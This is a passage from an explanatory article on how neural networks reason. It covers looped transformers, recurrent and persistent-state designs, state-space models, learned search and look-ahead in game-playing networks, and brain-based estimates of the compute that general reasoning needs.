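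At first the second pass overwrote the results of the first, and the numbers grew until the later layers received inputs unlike any in their training. Z.ai addressed this with a gate that sets how much of the update to keep for each token and each pass. The gate resembles InfiLoop's partial step, although InfiLoop loops thousands of times rather than twice. To save memory, the second pass mostly reuses the first pass's stored results for earlier tokens and adds its own 128-token window.

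Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs like an ordinary model three or four times its size, but the release has no benchmark scores for the model itself. The best evidence comes from a 30-billion-parameter test model, which Z.ai trained with and without the loop. Both versions had the same number of parameters and could write out their reasoning. The looped version scored 30.4% on AIME mathematics problems, compared with 19.2% for the version without the loop, and 56.3% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 47.6%. It also scored between 3 and 7 points higher on three other tests.

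The looped version, which runs some of its layers twice, scored 11 points higher on AIME than the ordinary version. That is a larger gain than would be expected if written steps already supplied everything a network lacked. However, Z.ai ran the comparison itself and gave the looped version about 10% more training computation. The ordinary version was also weak at mathematics, so the gain may be smaller in a stronger model.

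The looped version also wrote 2% to 15% less text. Z.ai takes this as a sign that some of the reasoning has moved from the text into the loop. Raschka offers a simpler explanation for the similar change in Astra, that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so backtracks less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol's reasoning is hidden. The two explanations could both be right, and Z.ai's figures fit either one. The full-size GLM-5.4 tends to write too much on long tasks anyway, which Z.ai calls "marathon thinking".

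### A new mechanism or a cheaper way to be deep

GLM-5.4 always runs its loop twice, so its forward pass unrolls into an ordinary stack of layers. It is therefore still perception-like computation, with 106 steps and fewer parameters than usual for that depth.

Most of the evidence on language models also points to depth as the cause of the gains. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Wilson, 2026) studies models that grow deeper during training, either by repeating layers more often or by adding separate ones. Of the changes Wilson tried, these two had the largest effect on how fast prediction improves with computation. One grown model with 7.4 billion parameters matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the computation. Vegesna and Dahal got steady gains from adding ordinary layers at a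 fixed width, up to 128 layers. But loops had an advantage in Wilson's experiments when training text was scarce and the model had to read it several times, because reusing layers made the model less prone to overfitting.

A supporter of scaling can accept nearly all of this. Depth has always been part of making a network bigger, though laboratories have mostly enlarged everything else. On this view, looping is mainly a way to save parameters. It also helps training, but an ordinary stack of layers can also get that benefit, as Saunshi and colleagues showed with their 24-layer model.

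The 2021 maze networks and InfiLoop are harder to fit in, because each kept improving when it ran for more steps than in training. That requires a step the network can keep applying. Copying the layers can reproduce any particular run, but someone has to decide in advance how many copies to make. Repeatedly applying the same step is recursion in the full sense, provided that the number of repetitions depends on the problem. Practice does not always meet this condition. The standard evaluation in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* switches off the learned stopping rule and gives every puzzle the maximum number of repetitions, so an easy puzzle takes as long as a hard one.

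The difference is still mostly theoretical for deployed models. In Merrill and Sabharwal's shuffling experiments, about five more layers doubled the number of shuffles a network could handle. At that rate, GLM-5.4's 28 extra layer runs could multiply the number by about fifty. For a chain of rules with no known shortcut, they would add about a third more rounds at best, and 28 extra ordinary layers would do the same. Z.ai next plans to give harder tokens more passes, which would make the loop a different kind of mechanism and not just a way to avoid adding layers. The loop would still start afresh at every token, so it would not by itself keep track of a changing situation from one input to the next.

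## Persistent state: carrying a changing situation forward

To follow a changing situation, a network needs a connection that carries what it computed from one input back to its early layers when the next input arrives. Mozer and colleagues argue that transformers lack this connection and that extra layers can't replace it.

### Why the state keeps rising

In the update $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, each state depends on the one before. A transformer layer can read results from earlier positions in a text only if lower layers computed them, so each new state has to sit at least one layer higher than the last. Suppose a 32-layer network follows a list of cup swaps one by one, and the ball's location after the first swap appears in layer 3. The location after the second swap can't appear before layer 4, and the location after the third can't appear before layer 5. The location after the thirtieth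 can't appear before layer 32, the last layer, so the network can't follow a thirty-first swap this way.

Running all the layers twice gives the network 64 levels, but the state still climbs at least one level per swap, because each run processes all the positions together. The network can now track at most 62 swaps. More runs would raise this limit, but any fixed number of runs still has one.

The rise can cause problems long before that, because lower layers can't use a result that first appears above them. For example, a model can fail a two-hop question because the linking fact appears in too late a layer. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which copying that fact back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures.

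### A hidden number and a river bank

Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two conversations. In the first, a user asks the fast version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number from 1 to 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answers "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, so the number would have to be both below 41 and above 70. In the second, Gemini 3 Thinking picks 42 in its private reasoning but still answers "lower" when the user guesses 42.

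In the second example, from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told that Fred took the day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. When asked about footwear, it advised against sandals on a river bank. When asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely, without mentioning that it had switched meanings. Mozer and colleagues explain this with an earlier study of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model. In that model, the word "bank" was still ambiguous in the early layers and was resolved to a river bank only in deeper ones. At later words, the early layers had access only to the ambiguous version, so the familiar link between banks and cash machines could override the river meaning.

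Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes got the bank question right, and newer, more powerful models get it wrong much less often. Some models still fail the guessing game, while others may have had training aimed at it.

Neither conversation needs nearly as many layers as a network has. In the guessing game, the model can look up the earlier answer of "lower" to 60, which means the answer to 70 must also be "lower". Likewise, "river bank" appeared in the conversation before the question about the cash machine. In both cases the model failed to use available information, which supports the claim about late results better than the claim that the layers run out.

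### What attention and written notes can do instead

Mozer and colleagues also explain that transformers do so well despite this limit because attention can often look information up instead of tracking it. A standard test for recurrent networks in the 1990s required them to notice one piece of information early in a sequence and retain it for a long time. This was hard enough to motivate new designs, but a transformer just looks back at the original item.

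Some updates can also be combined in a shallow computation, as the pairwise method does for shuffles. A model can also split the situation into parts. If two people move around a house, it can track each person separately and compute the two chains of updates in parallel.

When none of this works, a model can write the state down. Mozer and colleagues accept that this makes transformers more powerful, but call it "a cop out" for everyday inferences. Every note uses computation and room in the context. People may talk themselves through a calculus problem, but they don't keep reminding themselves how two characters in a novel are related.

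The comparison with people is a reason to want a different design, but it doesn't show that reasoning needs one. The efficiency argument is stronger, and researchers can test it by giving a model persistent state and measuring how much less it writes.

### Why transformers gave up recurrence

Transformers omit the connection to make training fast. The training text is known in advance, so a transformer can process every position at once, one layer at a time. If the first layer at each position needed the output of the last layer at the previous position, a 32-layer network would need 32,000 consecutive steps instead of 32 for a text of 1,000 tokens. The total arithmetic would be similar, but much less of it could happen in parallel.

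This matters less when a model generates text, because it produces one token at a time anyway. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that feeding the last layer's result into the next input adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

### State-space models

State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, carry a list of numbers from token to token within each layer, so the state doesn't have to move up through the layers. Training can still run in parallel because each update only multiplies the state and adds to it. For example, "double it and add 1" followed by "triple it and add 4" is the same as "multiply by 6 and add 7". A network can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs before the starting state has been computed.

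The restriction also stops them from tracking an arbitrary state. If we write the ball's place as (1, 0) when it is on the left and (0, 1) when it is on the right, a swap has to move the 1 from one slot to the other. Mamba can rescale each number and add something that depends on the input, but it can't copy one slot into another. S4 can mix the slots, but only in the same way at every step, whether or not there was a swap. A different encoding can get around this for some tasks. But the proof by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal that these designs stay within TC⁰ covers every encoding, so if the usual conjecture holds, neither can follow five cups indefinitely.

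The delta rule allows a richer update while still letting training run in parallel. It subtracts some multiple of the state's component along a chosen direction. For example, if the direction is "left minus right" and the state is (1, 0), subtracting the component once gives (½, ½), which no longer records where the ball is. Subtracting it twice gives (0, 1), which is a swap. The original version could subtract the component at most once, and later versions can subtract it up to twice. According to Mozer and colleagues, this gives the later versions capabilities beyond those of ordinary transformers, although any model that trains fully in parallel can update its state only in limited ways.

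### Feedback at every token or every block

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses recurrence in small networks with eight layers and 26 to 29 million parameters. The earlier layers process the whole text in parallel. The later layers also receive their own final output from the previous token, so they have to process the text one token at a time.

In one task, networks trained on series of 32 swaps had to track the order of five items through a series of swaps. A network with four recurrent layers gave the right final order 97% of the time after 256 swaps. An ordinary eight-layer transformer was right less than 1% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

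A faster option is to update the carried state once per block and process the tokens inside each block in parallel. The table shows how this affects the network with four recurrent layers. Speeds are for training on an ordinary processor.

| State updated | Order after 64 swaps | Odd or even number of ones in 64 digits | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 100% | 100% | 1× |
| Every four tokens | 20% | 99% | 2.3× |
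| Never | About 1% | 50% | 4.2× or more |

With four-token blocks, the network has to combine up to four swaps within its fixed number of layers before it can update the state. This is easy when tracking odd or even, but evidently hard when tracking the order of five items.

Even the recurrent versions stayed near chance when each step could be any of the 120 possible shuffles. Recurrence also didn't help networks trained on sums of up to eight digits to add 32-digit numbers.

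### Latent thoughts

Coconut, a method from 2024, adds silent steps between the question and the answer. In each step, the model uses the last layer's output directly as its next input, without first turning it into a word. The steps must run one after another, even in training, but there are few of them. Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, notes that Coconut used up to six on one benchmark. The model stops carrying its state this way once the answer begins, so the method helps with working out a reply but not with following events as they arrive.

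### Approximating recurrence in larger models

Passing the last layer's numbers to the next step at every token gives that step far more information than the token itself can. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the last layer holds thousands of numbers. To train such models in parallel, designers process the whole text several times. The first pass has no carried state. In each later pass, every position receives the previous pass's result for the position before it. After $k$ passes, information has travelled $k-1$ positions by this route, and designers rely on the results changing little after a few passes.

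This limits the computation needed for training, but a chain of updates much longer than the number of passes is never run in full during training. The approximation can also cause instability. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback ran for longer, and using three passes in 3% of the training batches fixed this. Their billion-parameter models, trained on up to 400 billion tokens, matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text.

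*The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) added a carried state to Qwen3.5-4B, an already trained model. Every layer can read from this state and write to it, and it adds only 2,752 parameters to the model's 4.2 billion. After 5 billion tokens of further training, the modified model scored 7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 13 points higher on AIME 2025 than a standard version trained on the same data. Both versions had Qwen3.5's delta-rule layers and could write out their reasoning, so the carried state added something that neither the layers nor the written reasoning had supplied.

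Part of the advantage came from extra computation, since each training token took 2.9 times as much. After adjusting for this, the model still led on competition mathematics, but its small lead on a broader set of tests disappeared. Its lead in mathematics fell from 7.5 points to 4.2 after reinforcement learning, although the margins of error are wide enough that some of the drop may be due to chance. Its solutions were 9% to 16% shorter, so the carried state replaced only a modest part of the writing.

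Cai and colleagues also tested whether a model can reason through the carried state itself. They trained both versions with meaningless filler in place of part of the written reasoning, then had them answer without writing out any steps. With the carried state, accuracy on the school-level word problems in GSM8K rose from 21% with no filler to 40% after 1,024 filler tokens. Across six benchmarks, filler raised this version's accuracy by 10 points and lowered the standard version's by about two. The gain vanished when the researchers set the carried state to zero at the filler positions. Each filler token added another sequential step, which doesn't happen in an ordinary transformer. This is good evidence that a network can reason through a hidden state, although 40% is far below the more than 90% that the standard version gets on GSM8K when it writes out its steps.

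A larger ordinary network may make better use of the same training computation than feedback does. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without feedback at sizes from 60 to 778 million parameters. At a fixed size, feedback cut the training computation needed to reach a given prediction error by up to 48%. But it made a model predict about as well as one with 10% to 19% more parameters, while increasing training computation by 20% to 27%. According to the paper's fitted scaling law, using that extra computation to train a larger plain transformer would lower the error slightly more. This favours the scaling view when size is unrestricted, though the larger model needs more computation to run. The study measured text prediction and general benchmarks, so it may understate the value of feedback for long chains of updates.

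### Two tests of added memory

Aviss's State Stream Transformer adds a carried state to Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model. Each layer mixes about 3% of its own output for the previous token into its computation for the current one, so the state stays within that layer. Aviss trained the model on 6,579 school-level maths examples, using two parallel passes that made each training step 2.08 times as long. The comparison model had the same training but no carried state. At test time, the new model can also make several passes per token.

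The main result is on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No carried state | 46.0% |
| Carried state, one pass per token | 51.0% or 55.1%, in two test set-ups |
| Carried state, four passes per token | 42.9% |
| Carried state, one to four passes, chosen using the correct answers | 61.1% |

The 61.1% is an upper bound, because it counts a question as solved if any of up to four attempts is right. The comparison model had one attempt, and extra attempts at multiple-choice questions raise the score partly by luck. When both models had one pass, the one with carried state got 10 or 18 more answers right. The gain on two maths benchmarks was a point or less, and the score on a programming test fell slightly. Using four passes on every question turned 36 of 109 correct answers into wrong ones, much like the overthinking in looped sudoku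 models.

Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, tested a much smaller network on hard sudokus. It has 3.2 million parameters and runs one block up to 18 times. The network solved 2.5% of the puzzles without extra memory and 57.4% with eight memory tokens, which are blank positions it can write to and read from on each run. When training rewarded the network for stopping early, more memory also reduced the average number of runs, from 11.6 with eight tokens to 8.3 with 64.

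The paper's title claims more than the experiment shows. Sapunov says the need for memory tokens is specific to this design, since other looped networks solve sudokus without them. When trained on only 1,000 original puzzles, the network solved 6% to 8% of new ones, while the Tiny Recursive Model solves around ten times that share. A sudoku also doesn't change while someone solves it, so the memory tokens serve as working space, not as a record of a changing situation.

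### What nobody has yet tried at scale

Of these remedies, developers already use only delta-rule layers in widely available models such as Qwen3.5. Wang and colleagues pretrained models of up to a billion parameters with approximate feedback, and it has been added to already trained models of 4.2 and 27 billion. Those additions don't show how a model of either size would develop if it carried state from the start of training.

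Exact feedback at every token comes closest to what Mozer and colleagues ask for, but its best results are on artificial tasks, in networks about a thousandth the size of Gemma 3. The four-token blocks come from the same small study. Zhang's *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), an earlier project page for that design, describes a version with 48 parallel and 48 recurrent layers, but says that gains in reasoning and hardware efficiency "remain to be established".

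## Search: whether trained networks look ahead or recognise good answers

Loops and persistent state let a solver take many steps, but something still has to choose the steps. Nwadike and colleagues include this choice in reasoning, which they define as a search through intermediate states.

One objection is that experts do much of their reasoning by recognition. A strong chess player sees many good moves at a glance, and an experienced doctor may identify a rash without working through the alternatives. Nwadike and colleagues partly agree. A model that has seen three school maths problems of one kind may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it can solve the next by something like "muscle memory". They don't count that as reasoning, so by their definition a model can stop reasoning about a kind of problem by getting better at it.

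Their definition can also cover a solver that only looks ahead, meaning it works out where a single line of play leads. Full search also requires alternative lines and a way to discard the bad ones.

Board games are good for separating recognition from search because the rules are fixed, playing strength is easy to measure, and a programmer can switch off the search program without changing the network.

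### How a network and a search program improve each other

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) built to play Go, combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each legal move and estimates who will win. The search program uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Starting from the current position, it picks a series of moves. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried.
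2. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network there.
3. It uses the network's estimate of the winner to update its record of every move on the path.
4. It repeats this many times, then plays the move it has tried most often.

This is search in the full sense, because the program turns to other moves when a promising one starts to look bad. The network supplies the recognition. On its own, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the complete program reached 5,185. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one.)

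The search results also train the network. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds a strong reply to the first move, so out of 100 tries it tries that move 15 times, the second 80 times and the third 5 times. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards 15%, 80% and 5%. In similar positions, the network now favours the second move before any search, so the search can look further ahead. Training a fast system to reproduce the results of a slower one is called distillation.

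AlphaGo Zero began with random play and used no human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that it later won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion.

### Chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's skill a network can learn. They collected the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates. At 50 milliseconds each, they would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

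"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters, trained to predict the Stockfish chess engine's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. To choose a move, a simple program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times per turn, and plays the one with the highest prediction. Each forward pass evaluates only one move, although people often describe the system as playing chess in one pass. The program compares the moves but never examines the opponent's replies, so any further look-ahead has to happen inside the network's layers.

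The table compares the transformer with AlphaZero (AlphaGo Zero's successor) and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. The ratings come from a tournament among these programs.

| Player | Search program | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
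| AlphaZero, 400 search rounds | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, position estimates only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 search rounds | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer can't have memorised most of the puzzles, because only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data. Size helped, since a smaller version with 9 million parameters solved only 88.9%. Among small networks with equal numbers of parameters, extra depth raised the share of puzzles solved from 55% with two layers to 81% with 16, but the share fell slightly with 32.

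The transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

The transformer also had trouble finishing won games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same 100% chance of winning, so nothing in its training favoured quick ones. In one game, a smaller version chose a mate in five moves over a mate in three. The transformer could also switch between winning plans from turn to turn, because it had no record of its earlier moves. To fix this, Stockfish chose among the top five moves when all five looked almost certain to win. The system that played on Lichess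 therefore used some search, but only in positions that were already won.

The transformer remained much weaker than Stockfish, whose evaluations it was trained to predict, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether a larger network would close the gap. The strongest engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, which are on a different scale from the Lichess ratings.

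### Looking for future moves inside a network

A network that plays well without a search program may be recognising good moves or working out future moves within its layers. Researchers have two main ways to find out which.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe might compute the fact itself, so researchers keep probes simple and also test them on untrained networks.

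An intervention changes some of a network's internal numbers partway through a forward pass. If the output changes as predicted, that is evidence that the network was using those numbers. The intervention might also have disrupted something unrelated, so researchers compare its effect with the effects of changes elsewhere in the network. Even a convincing result reveals only part of the network's procedure.

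*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applied both methods to a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without its search program. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

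Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square at a time with numbers from a slightly different position. In layer 10, doing this to the destination of White's second move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square changed to create the different position, was equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

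They also found an attention head that often carries information from the second move's destination back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 to zero. A probe identified the second move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, at least on difficult puzzles with one clear solution. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Both abilities varied greatly with the position.

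Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network. For each of the network's two highest-rated moves, they identified the 100 internal features that most influenced that move's probability. On average, the two sets shared only about 7% of their combined features. The network seems to evaluate rival moves in parallel and mostly separately. A wide network can follow several lines at once, so it has less need to backtrack than an ordinary search program, which follows one line at a time.

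The parallel evaluation can still be badly wrong. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn that seemed irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. A program that searched just one move ahead would certainly have found the checkmate.

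### A Sokoban agent that revises its plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A box in a corner is stuck there, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a small recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error. The network had no search program and no built-in model of what each move would do. It updated its internal state three times before every move.

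The researchers trained probes to read from the network whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. Together, the probes' outputs mapped the routes the boxes would take. In the examples the researchers examined, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. Sometimes a short route appeared first but was blocked, and a longer one replaced it. Of the cases described here, this comes closest to learned search in the full sense, although the evidence that the network drops bad routes comes from selected examples.

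Bush and colleagues found firmer evidence that the plans control what the agent does. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's internal numbers to mark the short route as unused and the long one as its first choice. The agent then solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they altered. With random changes of similar size, it did so about 30% of the time. Similar changes to the route of a box worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

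Extra time improved the plans. When the researchers made the agent wait five turns before moving, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that such an agent sometimes delays an irreversible move without being forced to. Its plan changed 60% faster while it moved in cycles than at other times.

Recurrence helps here but may not be necessary on a small board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an ordinary feedforward Sokoban agent. Their work shows that training can produce planning that nobody programmed, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose network would plan in unfamiliar surroundings.

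### Search in hidden steps

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, asked whether a language-model design could learn to search without examples of searching. In each problem, the model is given statements of the form "A is B", a starting term and two candidates, and must pick the candidate that the starting term leads to. The training problems needed chains of three to six statements, and the harder test problems seven to twelve.

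Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer transformer on the same 400,000 problems. One answered immediately, one wrote out a proof first, and one processed six meaningless tokens before answering. The other two took six hidden steps, feeding the last layer's output back in as the next input, much like Coconut. One of these could still access the problem when it answered, while the other had only its hidden states.

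Both hidden-step models were almost perfect on chains of the lengths seen in training and outperformed the other models on longer chains. The model that wrote proofs did well on the training lengths but had the worst results of any model on longer chains.

To see how the hidden-step models worked, the researchers made pairs of problems that differed in two links and had opposite answers, and copied a hidden state from one problem into the other. In the model that relied on its hidden states alone, copying a state could affect the answer from an early step if the changed links were near the start of the chain, but only from a later step if they were further along. This suggests that each state holds the set of terms reached so far, and that the next step extends the set. Eight of the network's 20 components accounted for most of this computation. When only those eight were active in the hidden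 steps, the network's choices on longer chains matched the full model's 90.9% of the time, compared with 52.7%, close to chance, when those eight were disabled.

The model followed all the branches in parallel, so it never had to backtrack from a dead end. It also covered more than one link per step, so it could follow chains of twelve links in six steps. Complexity theory allows this kind of shortcut for following links.

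The poor result for written proofs is only limited evidence about written reasoning in general, because those proofs showed the shortest path and none of the exploration needed to find it. The model therefore had to choose the right first link without looking further, and Cheng and Zhang found that it relied on a misleading clue, the number of links into and out of each term. Reinforcement learning might have taught it to write down dead ends and return from them.

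### Starting again with a guess

A network that has learned to improve its answer step by step can still get stuck. To address this in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) put a search program around the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) without retraining it.

If the model's first attempt at a puzzle doesn't seem good enough, the program finds a cell where the model is unsure, writes an alternative there as if it were part of the original puzzle, and runs the model again from scratch. It keeps the most promising guesses and adds further guesses to them. If that fails, it tries equivalent versions of the original puzzle, such as a sudoku with its digits relabelled.

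The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when no system could check its answer against the rules. The middle column gives the best result from other ways of using extra computation, such as running the loop for longer, adding random changes to the state, or using a differently trained recursive model.

| Puzzle | TRM alone | Best other method | TRM with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
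| Maze-Hard | 91.6 | 91.8 | 99.1 |
| Light-Up | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Nurikabe | 83.8 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| Tapa | 72.8 | 78.1 | 86.7 |
| Heyawake | 86.4 | 93.6 | 94.5 |

The gains on mazes and Tapa are clear, but the lead on Nurikabe is well within the variation between training runs. On sudoku, search produced about 92% fewer errors than running the same model's loop for longer with about the same computation. Guessing accounted for most of the gain, raising accuracy on a large sample of sudokus from 87.9% to 99.75%. Adding equivalent versions brought it to 99.81%.

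Shi and colleagues also looked at why longer loops fail. When the model had reached a wrong answer, they made random changes to its state and let it continue. None of these changes led to a correct answer, but random changes to the starting state led it to solve some of the same puzzles. In another test on failed sudokus, the chance of recovery fell sharply after only two rounds. The model had recursion and a state but couldn't reliably abandon a failing attempt, which is the part of search that the outside program added.

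This is good evidence that search can help more than repeating a learned step more times. It doesn't show that search has to happen outside the network, since Shi and colleagues did not try to train TRM to make and withdraw guesses itself.

### When the search takes place

Distillation trains a network on the results of earlier search, so the difference between recognition and search is partly a matter of when the search happens. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer needs little search during a game because Stockfish had already done the equivalent of 24 years of search to produce its training data. AlphaGo Zero searches during both training and play, and each round of training improves the network that guides the next search.

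Something similar may happen in language models. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe a reasoning model as guiding a search through possible chains of thought, and reinforcement learning as distilling the successful ones back into the model. This could explain some of the growth in no-CoT reasoning, if models come to do in one pass the steps they once had to write out.

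Supporters of scaling can point out that a network trained on the results of search may work largely by recognition. Those who think reasoning needs search can reply that the network would have had much less to learn without search. Both can be right, so a high score from a forward pass doesn't show that search was unnecessary.

Distillation should work best when similar problems have similar answers and training covers many of them, and it is riskier when a rare detail overturns the usual pattern. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles like this for the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. Partway through its layers, the network favoured the right move, but later layers replaced it. In 87% of these puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer play. The network still looked ahead much as it did on puzzles it solved. Weakening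 the preference for safer play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

The training method would have taught the network the correct moves if these positions had come up, so it did not cause the mistakes. When the researchers ran the search that normally produces Leela's training targets, an average of 93.1% of its tries went to the correct move. Even a search one move deep would have helped. When they ran the network on the position after each move, in 97% of the puzzles it rated the correct move above the one it had originally chosen.

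Distillation also needs results from an earlier search, and a game with new rules or an unsolved theorem may have none. Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained only to imitate a teacher is unlikely to become much better than that teacher. AlphaGo Zero got past this limit because its teacher was always its current network plus search, which was stronger than the network alone.

Some problems are too hard to distil completely. Sokoban on boards of any size is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists have proved that this class contains problems that a transformer with fixed layers and parameters can't solve in one pass. Unlike the result about five cups, this proof doesn't rest on a conjecture. Such a network therefore can't be right about every Sokoban level, however much it is trained on perfect solutions.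 A search program could solve every solvable level in principle, but it might take too long to be useful on large boards.

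## How large a system each view says general reasoning needs

A network that loops, searches or writes at length can do the work of a larger one, so the size that general reasoning needs depends on what one counts. There are four candidates:

- Parameters measure how much a network stores.
- FLOP/s measure how fast its hardware has to run.
- FLOP per answer measure the total work on one problem, however long it takes.
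- Training compute is all the arithmetic that went into setting the parameters.

As a rule of thumb, an ordinary transformer uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about 6 per parameter for each training token. The table applies this to two hypothetical models that each write 50 tokens a second and were trained on 10 trillion tokens.

| | Small model, long answer | Large model, short answer |
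|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens written | 10,000 | 100 |
| Time taken | 200 seconds | 2 seconds |
| FLOP/s | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ |
| FLOP per answer | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Training compute in FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 6 × 10²⁴ |

The large model has a hundred times as many parameters, but both do the same amount of arithmetic per answer. Looping further weakens the link between parameters and arithmetic, and so does a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token.

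### From the eye and the ear to the whole brain

Supporters of the perception view can use the brain to estimate how large a reasoning system needs to be. They pick a part of the brain that does a job computers can also do, work out how much computation a computer needs to do it, and scale that figure up to the whole brain.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, picked the retina. It reports edges and movements in about a million patches of an image, roughly ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each patch, so matching the retina takes

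$$100 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 = 10^9$$

instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Eric Drexler made a similar calculation in 2019 from tasks such as speech recognition. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 recognised speech about as well as people do, using around 10⁹ FLOP/s. Drexler guessed that speech recognition occupies about a thousandth of the human brain, so matching the whole brain would take about 10¹² FLOP/s.

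A later estimate starts from CoAtNet-7, an image-recognition network with 2.5 billion parameters. It needs 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image, or 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at ten images a second. The primary visual cortex has about 280 million neurons, 0.3% of the brain's total, so scaling the network's compute from that share to the whole brain gives about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Task | Computation for the task, per second | Assumed share of the brain | Whole brain, per second |
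|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting edges and movement | 10⁹ | 1/100,000, by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Recognising speech | 10⁹ | 1/1,000, by judgement | 10¹² |
| Recognising images | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 0.3%, by number of neurons | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

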